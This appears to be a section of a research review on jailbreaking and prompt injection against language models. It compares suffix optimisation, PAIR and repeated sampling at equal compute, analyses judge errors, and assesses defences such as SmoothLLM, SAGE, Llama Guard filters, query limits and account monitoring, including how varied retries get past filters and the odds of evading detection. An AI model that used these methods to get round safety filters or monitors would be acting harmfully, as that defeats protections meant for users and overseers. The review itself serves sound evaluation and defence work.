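A suffix can also work on models that the search never used. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial models from 2023. The best single suffix worked for 47% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, compared with 2% for the plain requests. It worked for only about 2% on Claude 2. Trying several suffixes on each request raised the GPT-3.5 figure to 87%, another case where a small set of varied attacks did better than one optimised attack.

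More optimisation did not always help. During a 500-step search, success on other models rose in the first half and then started to fall, even as the loss on the source models used in the search kept falling slowly. The suffix was probably becoming too specific to them. Lin and colleagues saw something similar with images, which came to depend on fine detail late in a search.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied why some suffixes carry over to new requests. They used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

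Their explanation centres on the refusal direction, v, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation once the suffix follows it, the suffix's push is

push = a·v − a′·v.

Push measures how far the suffix moves the model's internal state away from refusal. With the other measured properties at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the request's position along the refusal direction was a stronger predictor.

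Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds by at most 1.9, and it made almost no difference on Vicuna. Hughes and colleagues' audio analysis also found no link between a request's topic and the augmentations that made it succeed. Someone reusing a suffix therefore gains little by sorting requests by subject.

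Push is better for explaining transfer than for forecasting it, because Ball and colleagues measured it on the same request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting. It is also not very surprising that a model refuses less when its internal state moves away from refusal. To test whether push can guide a search, they added a reward for push to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2. The share of successful request-suffix combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but too large a reward reduced it to about 1%.

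Those rates are far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues' suffix achieved on held-out requests. The models differ, and so do the objectives. Each suffix in the transfer study targeted one request, while the earlier suffix had to work on 25 at once. On Llama 2, the joint search did better on its own requests than separate searches did on theirs, with success rates of 88% and 56%. Optimising over many requests can therefore produce a universal attack if the search has informative feedback and can reach an input that works universally.

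## Optimisation and sampling compared at equal cost

An optimiser may find a jailbreak partly by luck, because each step of the search can also sample another response from the model. Giving random tries the same budget separates the effect of optimisation from luck, but few papers do this.

### Why published success rates are hard to compare

One published comparison reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B for a method that only varies the sampling settings, against 31% for GCG, a gradient-guided suffix search. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the sampling method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If each try had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries would produce at least one with 98% probability.

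They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. An earlier benchmark had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model with about as many tries, and under 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, though, and many of the 160 requests were barely harmful. They also resampled at temperature 2, which is high enough to make some models incoherent.

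Using the same judge for every method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems whose true rate is 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of errors on each system. The same can happen with two attacks on one system. For instance, nonsense suffixes may produce confused answers that a judge misclassifies as harmful.

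*SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that counting a multi-turn attack as successful if it works at any of N turns gives the attacker N chances. Methods that sample many responses have a similar advantage. If the multi-turn attack succeeds less often than a single-message attack with N tries, the extra turns are a poor use of those tries.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) proposes a score that falls as an attack makes more calls. A success counts as 1 − 0.2(K/N)², where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the method's own budget. The penalty therefore removes at most a fifth of the credit for a success. Because N is each method's own budget, the score penalises 20 rounds of PAIR's rewriting as heavily as 250 steps of GCG.

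Their undiscounted results are more informative. On three older open models, PAIR succeeded on 17%, 31% and 60% of requests after up to 20 rounds. A method that rewrites each request once succeeded on 16%, 25% and 61%. With about 100 requests per model, chance could explain the difference between the two methods on each model. Menon and Cheng had chosen that rewriting method because it did well on another benchmark, so a typical single rewrite might do worse.

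### Dividing a budget between steps and responses

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put optimisation and sampling into one budget. An attack takes T optimisation steps and samples nₜ responses to the prompt it has at step t. Its total cost must stay within a budget B:

Σₜ (cost of step t + nₜ × cost of one response) ≤ B.

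GCG normally spends almost everything on steps and samples one response at the end, whereas Best-of-N spends everything on responses.

The researchers measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. They ran five attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7. They could then work out what different splits of compute between optimisation and sampling would have achieved.

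Besides GCG and PAIR, the comparison included AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written templates; BEAST, which builds an attack token by token; and REINFORCE-GCG, which adds a judge's scores to GCG. The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two models with extra protection. One was a Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", which are meant to interrupt harmful answers. The other was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to go back to refusing even after it has started to comply.

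The table shows the cost of one step, measured in sampled responses, and the ASR with one response and with 50:

| Method | Cost of one step | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 response | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 responses | Llama 2 7B, 1 response | Llama 2 7B, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 322 | 71% | 96% | 1% | 4% |
| BEAST | 45 | 21% | 52% | 0% | 4% |
| GCG | 92 | 32% | 65% | 6% | 37% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37% | 68% | 12% | 54% |
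| PAIR | 35 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 12% |

Sampling more responses always helps, so a higher ASR with 50 responses than with one is expected. But after 250 steps of GCG, another 50 responses add only about 0.2% to the compute. At equal compute, moving effort from optimisation to sampling raised ASR by up to 37 percentage points. It also matched the standard attack's ASR with up to 100 times less compute.

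Both figures are the largest gains in the study, measured against attacks that sampled a single response after all their steps. The most efficient way to match the harm those attacks achieved was usually to take fewer steps and sample 100 to 200 responses. For higher levels of harm, the best number of responses was often close to 500, the most the researchers tried.

Sampling all the responses from the final prompt, spreading them over the whole search, and concentrating them in the last few steps gave similar results. In theory, sampling from independent prompts is at least as good for getting one success as sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. But successive prompts from one search resemble each other, which may explain why spreading the responses brought no clear advantage.

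FLOPs are a suitable measure for comparing attacks when the attacker runs the target model. Attackers who use a commercial model pay per call instead, and a round of PAIR and a random try each take one call to the target. The large savings in compute therefore don't carry over directly to attacks on commercial models.

Sampling many responses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had flagged, and Beyer and colleagues used the results to correct their success rates. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the correction lowered the rate from 32% to 25% with one response and from 65% to 62% with 50. The paper reports the judge's precision on single responses as 59%, but the corrected rates imply about 79%. The correction for 50 responses seems to treat the judge's errors as independent, so it may be too small if the judge repeatedly makes mistakes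 on the same requests.

### What optimisation changes about the answers

The judge scored each response for harm from 0 to 1. The scores tended to form three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers from about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. These groups persisted throughout the attacks, and the overall distribution moved relatively little. Some highly harmful answers appeared before most of the optimisation was done.

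GCG was the clearest exception. It made refusals less common, but on three of the four models it didn't make compliant answers more likely to be harmful. This is roughly what one would expect, since its usual objective rewards a compliant opening. REINFORCE-GCG showed the same pattern even though its objective rewards harm directly, and Beyer and colleagues could not explain why.

Even GCG's gains were modest for a single response. Between step 5 and step 250, its single-response ASR rose from 22% to 37% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 11% to 20% on Gemma. With 50 responses, ASR rose much more, from 46% to 79% on Llama and from 44% to 87% on Gemma. A small rise in the chance of success per response can therefore make a large difference over many responses. These figures come from a separate table, which gives GCG higher rates than the table above.

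The researchers used this to design a different objective, which makes the model's first word less predictable instead of pushing it towards a particular opening. On Llama 3.1 8B, this did worse than the usual objective with one sampled response (29% against 37%), but slightly better with 50 (84% against 79%). Which optimiser looks better can therefore depend on the number of responses sampled.

### Does PAIR refine, or just try again?

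Beyer and colleagues suspected that methods like PAIR succeed more because of the responses they collect along the way than because their prompts improve. Their evidence is mixed. The main text lists PAIR, after GCG, as one of only two methods whose prompts consistently improved, but an appendix states that PAIR did not meaningfully change the refusal rate or the harmfulness of compliant answers.

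In their results for Llama 3.1 8B, sampling each unaltered request 100 times succeeded on 44% of requests, while PAIR with 50 responses succeeded on 36%. PAIR's usual 20 rounds plus those 50 responses would take as much compute as roughly 550 to 750 samples of an unaltered request. With 1,000 samples per unaltered request, the success rate was 61%.

PAIR compares better on the other models. Sampling the plain requests 1,000 times succeeded on 45% of them for Gemma, 9% for the model with circuit breakers and 9% for the deeply aligned Llama 2. PAIR with 50 responses reached 44%, 5% and 12%. Its rewriting seems to have helped on Llama 2, but not enough to show a general advantage over sampling at similar compute.

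GCG does better in the same comparison, at least on the deeply aligned Llama 2, where it reached a 37% success rate. Its 250 steps use about as much compute as generating 23,000 responses, and nobody sampled the plain requests that often. The success rate of the plain requests roughly doubled between 100 and 1,000 samples. If it kept doubling with every tenfold increase in samples, it would reach about 23% at 23,000 samples. On Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, sampling the plain requests 1,000 times came close to GCG's 65% with about a twentieth of the compute.

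*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contains a more direct test. An attacking model had ten turns to get a harmful answer past a monitor, and after each turn it learned whether it had evaded the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers used 100 requests concerning cyber misuse and ran the attack 20 times on each. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded, they estimated the success rate of T independent repeats of the first turn as

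1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ.

Independent repeats did better than refinement in total over the 100 requests, for every T from 2 to 10. Refinement also needs more compute because the attacking model has to process its earlier attempts.

The formula probably understates how well repetition works. A request with a 1% chance of success on the first turn will usually fail in all 20 runs, and the formula then estimates its chance as zero. For such a request, the average estimate for ten repeats is about 8%, while the true chance is nearly 10%. The test therefore slightly favours refinement, but refinement still did worse than repetition.

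In another version, the attacking model also received three randomly chosen successes and failures from other runs. This did better than independent repeats, but the margin was negligible and didn't justify the extra complexity. These results don't contradict the original work on PAIR, which, according to the paper, had no comparison with independent repeats.

Optimisation did help when applied to the attacking model's general instructions. The researchers improved these with AlphaEvolve, a program that has language models revise and test candidates, and success on the first turn rose from 20% to 26%. Turn-by-turn refinement still did worse than repetition afterwards. Improving the source of fresh tries was more useful here than refining each try, much as a shared prefix made Best-of-N faster.

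### Random templates against refinement

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared PAIR with independent random choices from eight known jailbreak templates. They tested open models on 200 HarmBench requests, with ten random seeds and up to ten tries per request. The last column below shows how much compute PAIR needed to break half of the requests, relative to the random templates:

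| Model | Random templates, 10 tries | PAIR, 10 rounds | Relative compute for PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 67% | 75% | 2.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 97% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 98% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 83% | 75% | 1.8 |

Random templates reached 50% ASR with less compute on every model where the researchers ran both methods. But PAIR had the higher ASR after ten tries on three of the five models in the table. Someone limited by calls rather than compute might therefore prefer PAIR on Qwen3 4B.

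The templates had an advantage because people had already designed and tested them, and the FLOP count leaves out that work. PAIR began with the plain request and used a fairly small attacking model, which received the target's last response and a yes-or-no verdict on it. GCG did poorly in this comparison, but it ran for at most ten steps, and it normally takes hundreds.

### Refinement with better feedback

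More informative feedback may give refinement an advantage. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a conversational attack that removes unsuccessful turns from the target's view but keeps notes on why they failed. Against GPT-4o, one run of at most 20 calls succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests. None of the three other conversational methods exceeded 15.6%, even with five runs and up to 100 calls. The new method had a similar advantage on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. All three target models date from 2024.

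More tries can't explain the method's advantage, since its rivals had five times as many. Novikova and colleagues also tested a version that removed failed turns but kept no memory of them, which amounts to retrying from the same point in the conversation. They report that most of the method's gains came from the memory of rejected turns. This is good evidence that feedback helped in their set-up.

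With five runs, or up to 100 calls, the method succeeded on 42.2% of requests for GPT-4o and 41.1% for GPT-4o mini. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, Best-of-N, which makes independent single-message tries with random changes, reached 49.4% and 64.1% after 100 tries. The comparison is only rough because the requests and judges differed, and Hughes and colleagues accepted incomplete answers. But it gives no sign that remembering failures works better than random changes within about 100 calls.

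As feedback, a judge scored each turn from 0 to 100, but Novikova and colleagues found that the score worked as a coarse threshold and didn't measure progress towards success. Requiring every turn to beat the previous best score made the attack stall near the top of the scale.

*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) gives the attacker a judge's assessment of several aspects of each failure. With ten calls per request, the method succeeded on an average of 84.4% of requests across five open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP, an earlier refinement method. On Claude Haiku 5.5, its success rate rose from 14% with five calls to 31% with 40, compared with 25% for TAP with 40. The comparisons with TAP suggest that better feedback makes refinement more efficient. The rise with more calls is weaker evidence, because independent attempts on requests of varying difficulty can produce a similar curve.

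With reinforcement learning, much of the search happens during training, as an attacking model practises on a target and learns from its rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers this way and found that they transferred well to unfamiliar models and requests. The study compares them with untrained attackers, models stripped of their safety training and a rival method. These comparisons can show that training improves an attacker, but not whether using the training calls for random attempts would have achieved more.

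Training also made the attacks less varied, and two recent remedies didn't solve the problem. Repeated tries could therefore help less, because similar attacks can keep failing on the same requests. A fair comparison would include the calls made in training, divided among all the requests the attacker is later used on.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

The strongest results for adaptive search come from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

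Only two of the defences were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or other outside material redirect the model. An injection usually counted as successful if the model carried out the attacker's task, so those success rates aren't directly comparable with jailbreak rates.

Nasr and colleagues compared their attacks mainly with fixed attacks from earlier work, and did not include a random-sampling baseline that used the same amount of compute. They assumed an attacker with plenty of compute and weren't trying to measure efficiency. Their results show that the defences fail against a determined attacker, but not how much of the attacks' success came from feedback and how much from extra tries.

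The query counts suggest that the evolutionary search succeeded partly by making more attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, it succeeded in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries to the first success. It generated eight candidates per round, so about half of the successes probably came within two rounds, before much refinement. Independent attempts that each had a 5% chance of success would have a similar median. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with medians of 38 to 110 queries depending on the defence, so the search had more rounds in which to refine its candidates.

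Other results are hard to explain by extra attempts alone. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored poorly at first, made a few attempts that partly worked, and then improved quickly until it had an attack suited to that defence. Against another, giving the evolutionary search full details of the defence raised its success rate from 76% to 95%.

The results for circuit breakers suggest the same conclusion. Beyer and colleagues broke only 9% of requests on their protected model with 1,000 plain samples per request, while the reinforcement-learning attack reached 100% against the same type of defence. However, the studies used different judges, and the attacker was a capable model with no safety training, so its attempts may have been much better than plain requests even before reinforcement learning. The comparison lacks a control in which the same attacker gets as many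 tries without further training.

Nasr and colleagues gave their evolutionary method written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, because they thought a yes-or-no score was too uninformative and would essentially reduce the method to random search. Models' sensitivity to wording was one reason they recommended optimisers that work directly on text over gradient-based ones, but they did not treat this fragility as a reason to give up on optimisation.

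The search used by Nasr and colleagues still benefited from some of the strengths of random sampling. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 allowed queries, and results varied widely between runs. The researchers expected running several searches in parallel to help more than making one search longer.

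## Measuring and defending systems that face many tries

A defence that stops nearly every attack in a test of single tries can still fail against someone who keeps trying. *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026) tested two defences on the open model Gemma-2-9B, with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE, which instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of the tries. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens each request, stopped 95.6%. SAGE let through about a twentieth as many tries as Llama Guard, but at least one try succeeded for 12 of the 100 requests, compared with 10 for Llama Guard.

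### Why a per-try rate misleads

SAGE let through about 20 of the 10,000 tries, an average of fewer than two for each broken request. Llama Guard let through about 440, all on 10 of the 100 requests, an average of 44 each. Once a request has been broken, further successes on it don't raise the attack success rate (ASR), so most of Llama Guard's failures had no effect on its ASR.

If every request had the same 4.4% chance per try, 100 tries would break a request with probability

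1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰⁰ = 99%.

Llama Guard lost only 10% of the requests because its failures were concentrated on the same ones. A per-try failure rate of 4.4% can therefore mean losing either a tenth of the requests or nearly all of them. For SAGE's 0.2%, the same formula gives 18%, not far above the 12% observed.

The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the two defences, since SAGE's count on Gemma moved from 15 to 8 between runs of a similar test. But more tries would probably raise SAGE's count more than the other defence's. If most of the broken requests succeeded only once or twice in 100 tries, others with similar odds probably failed by chance.

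The number of requests counted as broken also depends on how harmful an answer has to be. In a related set of tests against SAGE, the researchers did a second count that included only requests for which at least one answer gave details of practical use. The number of broken requests fell from 67 to 24 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 15 to 1 on Gemma. Many tries can therefore produce a high ASR even when most of the successes are vague answers.

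### Screening and answering in one step

With SAGE, the model writes its assessment and its answer in a single response, so each new try produces a new safety verdict as well as a new answer. A request that the model rejects 99 times out of 100 may get through on the next try. SelfDefend, another published defence, uses a separate model, run at temperature 0, to judge whether the request is harmful, so the same input should always get the same verdict.

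To see how much this matters, the researchers ran the target model at temperature 1 and again at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in its responses. The table gives the number of requests broken within 100 tries, out of 100, at each setting:

| Target model | No defence, T = 1 / T = 0 | SAGE, T = 1 / T = 0 | SelfDefend, T = 1 / T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 / 83 | 59 / 16 | 21 / 13 |
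| Gemma-2-9B | 97 / 74 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 / 86 | 17 / 1 | 20 / 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 / 81 | 25 / 14 | 18 / 15 |

Removing the randomness cut SAGE's losses far more than those of the undefended models. SelfDefend's losses changed much less, except on Llama-3.1-8B. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore advises developers to screen requests in a separate step with a fixed verdict.

That advice removes one way to exploit repeated attempts, but it doesn't guarantee a stronger system. At temperature 1, SelfDefend failed on more requests than SAGE on Gemma and slightly more on Qwen. On the 70B model, the difference in how the two defences responded to temperature could be due to chance. A separate screening step also takes time and compute, and it may block harmless requests. The study didn't measure these effects.

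An attacker can get around a fixed verdict by changing the input. On Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard failed on 13 of 100 requests when every try used identical text, and on 57 when the wording varied from try to try. The same variation made no clear difference for SAGE, which failed on 67 and 74. Using both defences could help because they fail in different ways, but nobody has tested the pair against the varied attack that broke each of them alone.

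### False successes add up

Judging errors matter more as defences improve, because successful attacks become rare while false positives keep adding up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 10% of requests after 100 tries each and about 63% after 1,000.

Published error rates are much higher than 0.1%. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best automated judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless responses in one set and 3.9% in another. Those rates don't apply directly to a search of many tries, because most failed tries against a well-protected model end in a plain refusal, which is easy to grade. The second set left out refusals and so contained more ambiguous responses.

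Defences can also make responses unusually hard to grade. Hughes and colleagues reported false-positive rates of 1% to 6% for most text models but 43% and 38% for two defended systems. These can't be shares of all responses, since even a 1% error rate would have ended nearly every search within a few hundred tries. The defended systems were a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers and Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan. Cygnet's responses often broke off partway, which may have made them harder to classify.

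After the manual review, Best-of-N still succeeded on 52% of requests against the circuit breakers and 67% against Cygnet, with up to 10,000 tries. The researchers had to adjust Cygnet's system prompt to get the latter result. Without the review, the judge's errors would have inflated both success rates.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses. The judges' attack success rates differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. A defence can therefore look better or worse simply because it changes the style of the responses. The researchers recommend checking a sample of perhaps 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence.

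### What human checks found

Biroli checked 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in more detail. The human labelling was blind to the judges' verdicts and counted partial or garbled harmful content as harmful. After weighting by how common each kind of verdict was, 79% of the responses flagged by a stricter judge were harmful, compared with 14% of those flagged by his main judge and 88% of those flagged by both.

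The main judge did worst on the requests that mattered most for the growth curve. For the 20 hardest requests, 97 of the responses that only this judge had flagged were labelled, and just 2 of them were harmful. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests, so even a request that the model never answered harmfully would appear to succeed after about 70 tries.

Both judges also missed harmful responses. Of 96 labelled responses that neither had flagged, 3 were harmful. The judges had passed 3.8 million of the 4 million responses, so if the same rate held across all of those, they missed about 120,000 harmful responses, roughly four times as many as the flagged responses contained. The rate is based on only three harmful responses, and its margin of error runs from 1% to 9%, but even at 1% the judges missed more harmful responses than they caught.

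In a search of many tries, a judge's false alarms are usually more serious than its misses. A judge that catches only a quarter of the harmful responses makes a request look about four times as hard to break, so the search takes longer but can still succeed. A single false alarm, however, is enough to count a safe request as broken. When measuring a per-try rate, misses can matter just as much as false alarms.

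Judges also disagree because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues graded an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a language model that looked for specific, convincing answers. In a review of 50 responses from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap.

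When the study repeatedly sampled responses to plain requests, the phrase check counted every request as broken, a trained classifier counted 80%, and the language model counted half. The researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Some responses that passed the cruder checks were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. But no judge was always the strictest. For an attack that hides requests in fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the language model found them in 37% of cases.

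### Asking for more than one verdict

A panel of judges can filter out errors that only one judge makes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a jailbreak counts only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, call the response harmful. Suppose each judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, independently of the others. At least four would wrongly flag the same response about 0.003% of the time. If an attack produced 1,000 harmless responses per request, the panel would record a false success on about 3% of requests, compared with virtually all requests for a single judge.

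The real benefit is probably smaller, because judges tend to err on the same responses. The judges on a panel also have to be about equally strict. One of the three judges on the study's earlier panel confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged responses, so the rule ended up depending on a single vote.

The consistency metric that Monteuuis and colleagues proposed in May 2026 instead requires repeated harmful verdicts from one judge. If the judge flags a borderline response half the time, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowers its chance of counting as a success from 50% to about 0.1%.

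The judge's settings therefore matter. With ten verdicts, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered ASR by 15 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop being from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction describes the 54-point change as an increase, but the results show a decrease.) The test set had only ten requests, so these figures are rough.

Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't correct its consistent errors. A consistency score that requires every attempt to succeed is the wrong measure for a defender, since an attacker may need only one success.

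### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, exploits the fragility of some jailbreaks. It makes several copies of an incoming prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. It then checks which responses are harmful and returns one from the majority. A fragile jailbreak should fail on most copies.

With ten copies, a harmful response gets through only if at least six copies succeed, because a tie goes to the defence. If each copy succeeds independently with probability p, the attack beats the vote with probability

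Σ C(10, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from 6 to 10.

Here C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of ten. The table shows how quickly the result changes with p:

| Success rate of each copy | Attack beats one vote | At least once in 100 attempts | At least once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.015% | 1.5% | 77% |
| 20% | 0.64% | 47% | over 99.9% |

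If an attempt would succeed 10% of the time without smoothing, smoothing makes it nearly 700 times less likely to succeed, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts will still probably get through. The defender also has to generate 100,000 model responses to handle those attempts.

The calculation assumes that every input is equally fragile, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose one input in ten has copies that work 60% of the time, while copies of the others work about 4.4% of the time. The average copy still succeeds 10% of the time, but the attack now beats the vote on about 6% of attempts instead of 0.015%. Random tries would quickly find an input whose copies often work. An iterative search could also look for such inputs directly, as the image attacks by Lin and colleagues favoured images whose neighbours worked.

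A related defence, SemanticSmooth, showed the same weakness in tests. It rewords a prompt in five ways and takes a vote. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, it cut one attack's per-try success rate from about 50% to 33% on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but ASR within 100 tries fell by only two and four percentage points, respectively. On Gemma, however, it cut ASR from 97% to 54%. The set-up favoured the defence because its internal judge saw each request in plain form, whereas a real defender would see only the disguised version.

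### What the guarantee covers

SmoothLLM came with a mathematical guarantee, which rests on the assumption that a suffix is k-unstable, so that changing k or more of its characters always stops it. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the defence changes M characters at random. Let X be the number of changes that land in the suffix. Leaving aside the small chance that a replacement matches the original character, a copy defeats the attack with probability

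α = Pr[X ≥ k] = Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

summed over all possible values of i from k upwards. With N copies, the defence succeeds if at least half of them defeat the attack:

Pr[defence succeeds] = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that a suffix never works after k or more changes, and real suffixes fail less abruptly. The 2025 certificate in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* allows such a suffix to still work with probability up to ε. This lowers the guaranteed value of α to (1 − ε) × Pr[X ≥ k] and leaves the rest of the calculation the same. Setting ε to zero gives the original guarantee.

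To choose k and ε, the paper fits a curve to the success of altered suffixes on Llama 2:

ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013.

On this curve, the success rate drops below 5% once six characters have changed, so k = 6 corresponds to ε = 0.05. The success rate never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change.

The paper's worked example uses a 240-character prompt, including a 100-character suffix, and changes 24 characters in each copy. Those figures give each copy at least a 92.9% chance of defeating the attack. With ten copies, an attack beats the vote at most about 0.002% of the time, but over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 19%.

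The example requires only a 95% chance that the defence succeeds. A system that only just met this requirement would have a 99.4% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. A guarantee for repeated attacks therefore has to be based on the number of attempts. To keep the total risk below 5% over 10,000 such attempts, each vote's chance of failure would have to be below about 1 in 195,000.

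The new certificate models fragility more realistically, but it still assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. The researchers estimated ε from two known attacks on models with 7 billion parameters. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive random changes could produce a much higher ε, and the certificate would then no longer apply.

### Filters, query limits and monitoring

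A filter can stop a prompt before the target model answers it. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues proposed one against Best-of-N in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), using an evaluator model to judge each prompt. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested Llama Guard as a filter on Llama-3.1-8B. Within 100 tries, Best-of-N with random character changes succeeded on 89 of 100 requests without the filter and 16 with it.

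The filter provided only part of the protection. It let through at least one altered version of each of 53 requests, but many of those versions didn't get a harmful answer from the target. Random changes that hide a request from a filter can also make the request harder for the target to understand. A more capable target might understand more of these altered requests, so the protection could weaken even if the filter stayed the same.

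The researchers also tried to undo the random changes before screening by standardising letter case, spacing and unusual characters. Afterwards, 100 altered versions of a request were still all different. A developer who relies on such cleaning should measure how many versions it merges.

Query limits directly restrict the number of tries. In results from Hughes and colleagues (2024), allowing 100 tries per request instead of 10,000 would have nearly halved ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but cut it by only about a third on GPT-4o mini. Limits therefore work much better against requests that are hard to jailbreak than against easy ones. They also depend on the provider recognising that differently altered prompts are the same request, and that several accounts may belong to one person.

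Providers that monitor prompts can use failed tries to detect an attack. Beyer and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on evaluations that large numbers of very similar prompts look suspicious and are easier to filter. A method that finds one reliable input with few calls would be harder to spot. Simply counting calls doesn't capture this advantage of optimisation, which matters particularly if the attacker can search on another model.

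A simple calculation shows how good monitoring has to be. Suppose each try succeeds with probability q and, independently, gets the account blocked with probability d. If a success on the same try as the block still counts, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

q / (q + d − qd).

If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding (q) and each failed try has a 5% chance of being caught (d), an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being caught. With unlimited tries, the attacker would eventually succeed. If d is also 1%, the chance is about 50%. Even with d at 5%, someone with five accounts would have a 60% chance unless the provider linked them. Monitoring therefore works well when it catches failed tries more often than tries succeed, and when new accounts are hard to get.

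OpenAI describes several such layers for GPT-6 Astra. Besides the model's own refusals, the company uses classifiers, later detection of misuse, safeguards that take account of earlier conversations, and more caution with accounts it considers higher risk. It has also trained the model to adjust its behaviour for flagged users. These layers could recognise repeated tries that look harmless one at a time, but listing them doesn't measure how many persistent attackers they stop.

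### What developers report by number of attempts

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the number of attempts can matter. According to VentureBeat, a prompt-injection attack on a system that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

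If each attempt in the graphical test had the same independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 99% within 24 attempts. It was still below 80% after 200, so the successes were probably concentrated on some of the scenarios, as they were for Llama Guard. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking but raises the same measurement problem. At 200 attempts, the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the breaches, so they look less effective than a single-attempt test might suggest.

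Headline results for later models are harder to interpret this way. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. That ranks the model against others but doesn't show how likely an attacker who keeps trying is to succeed.

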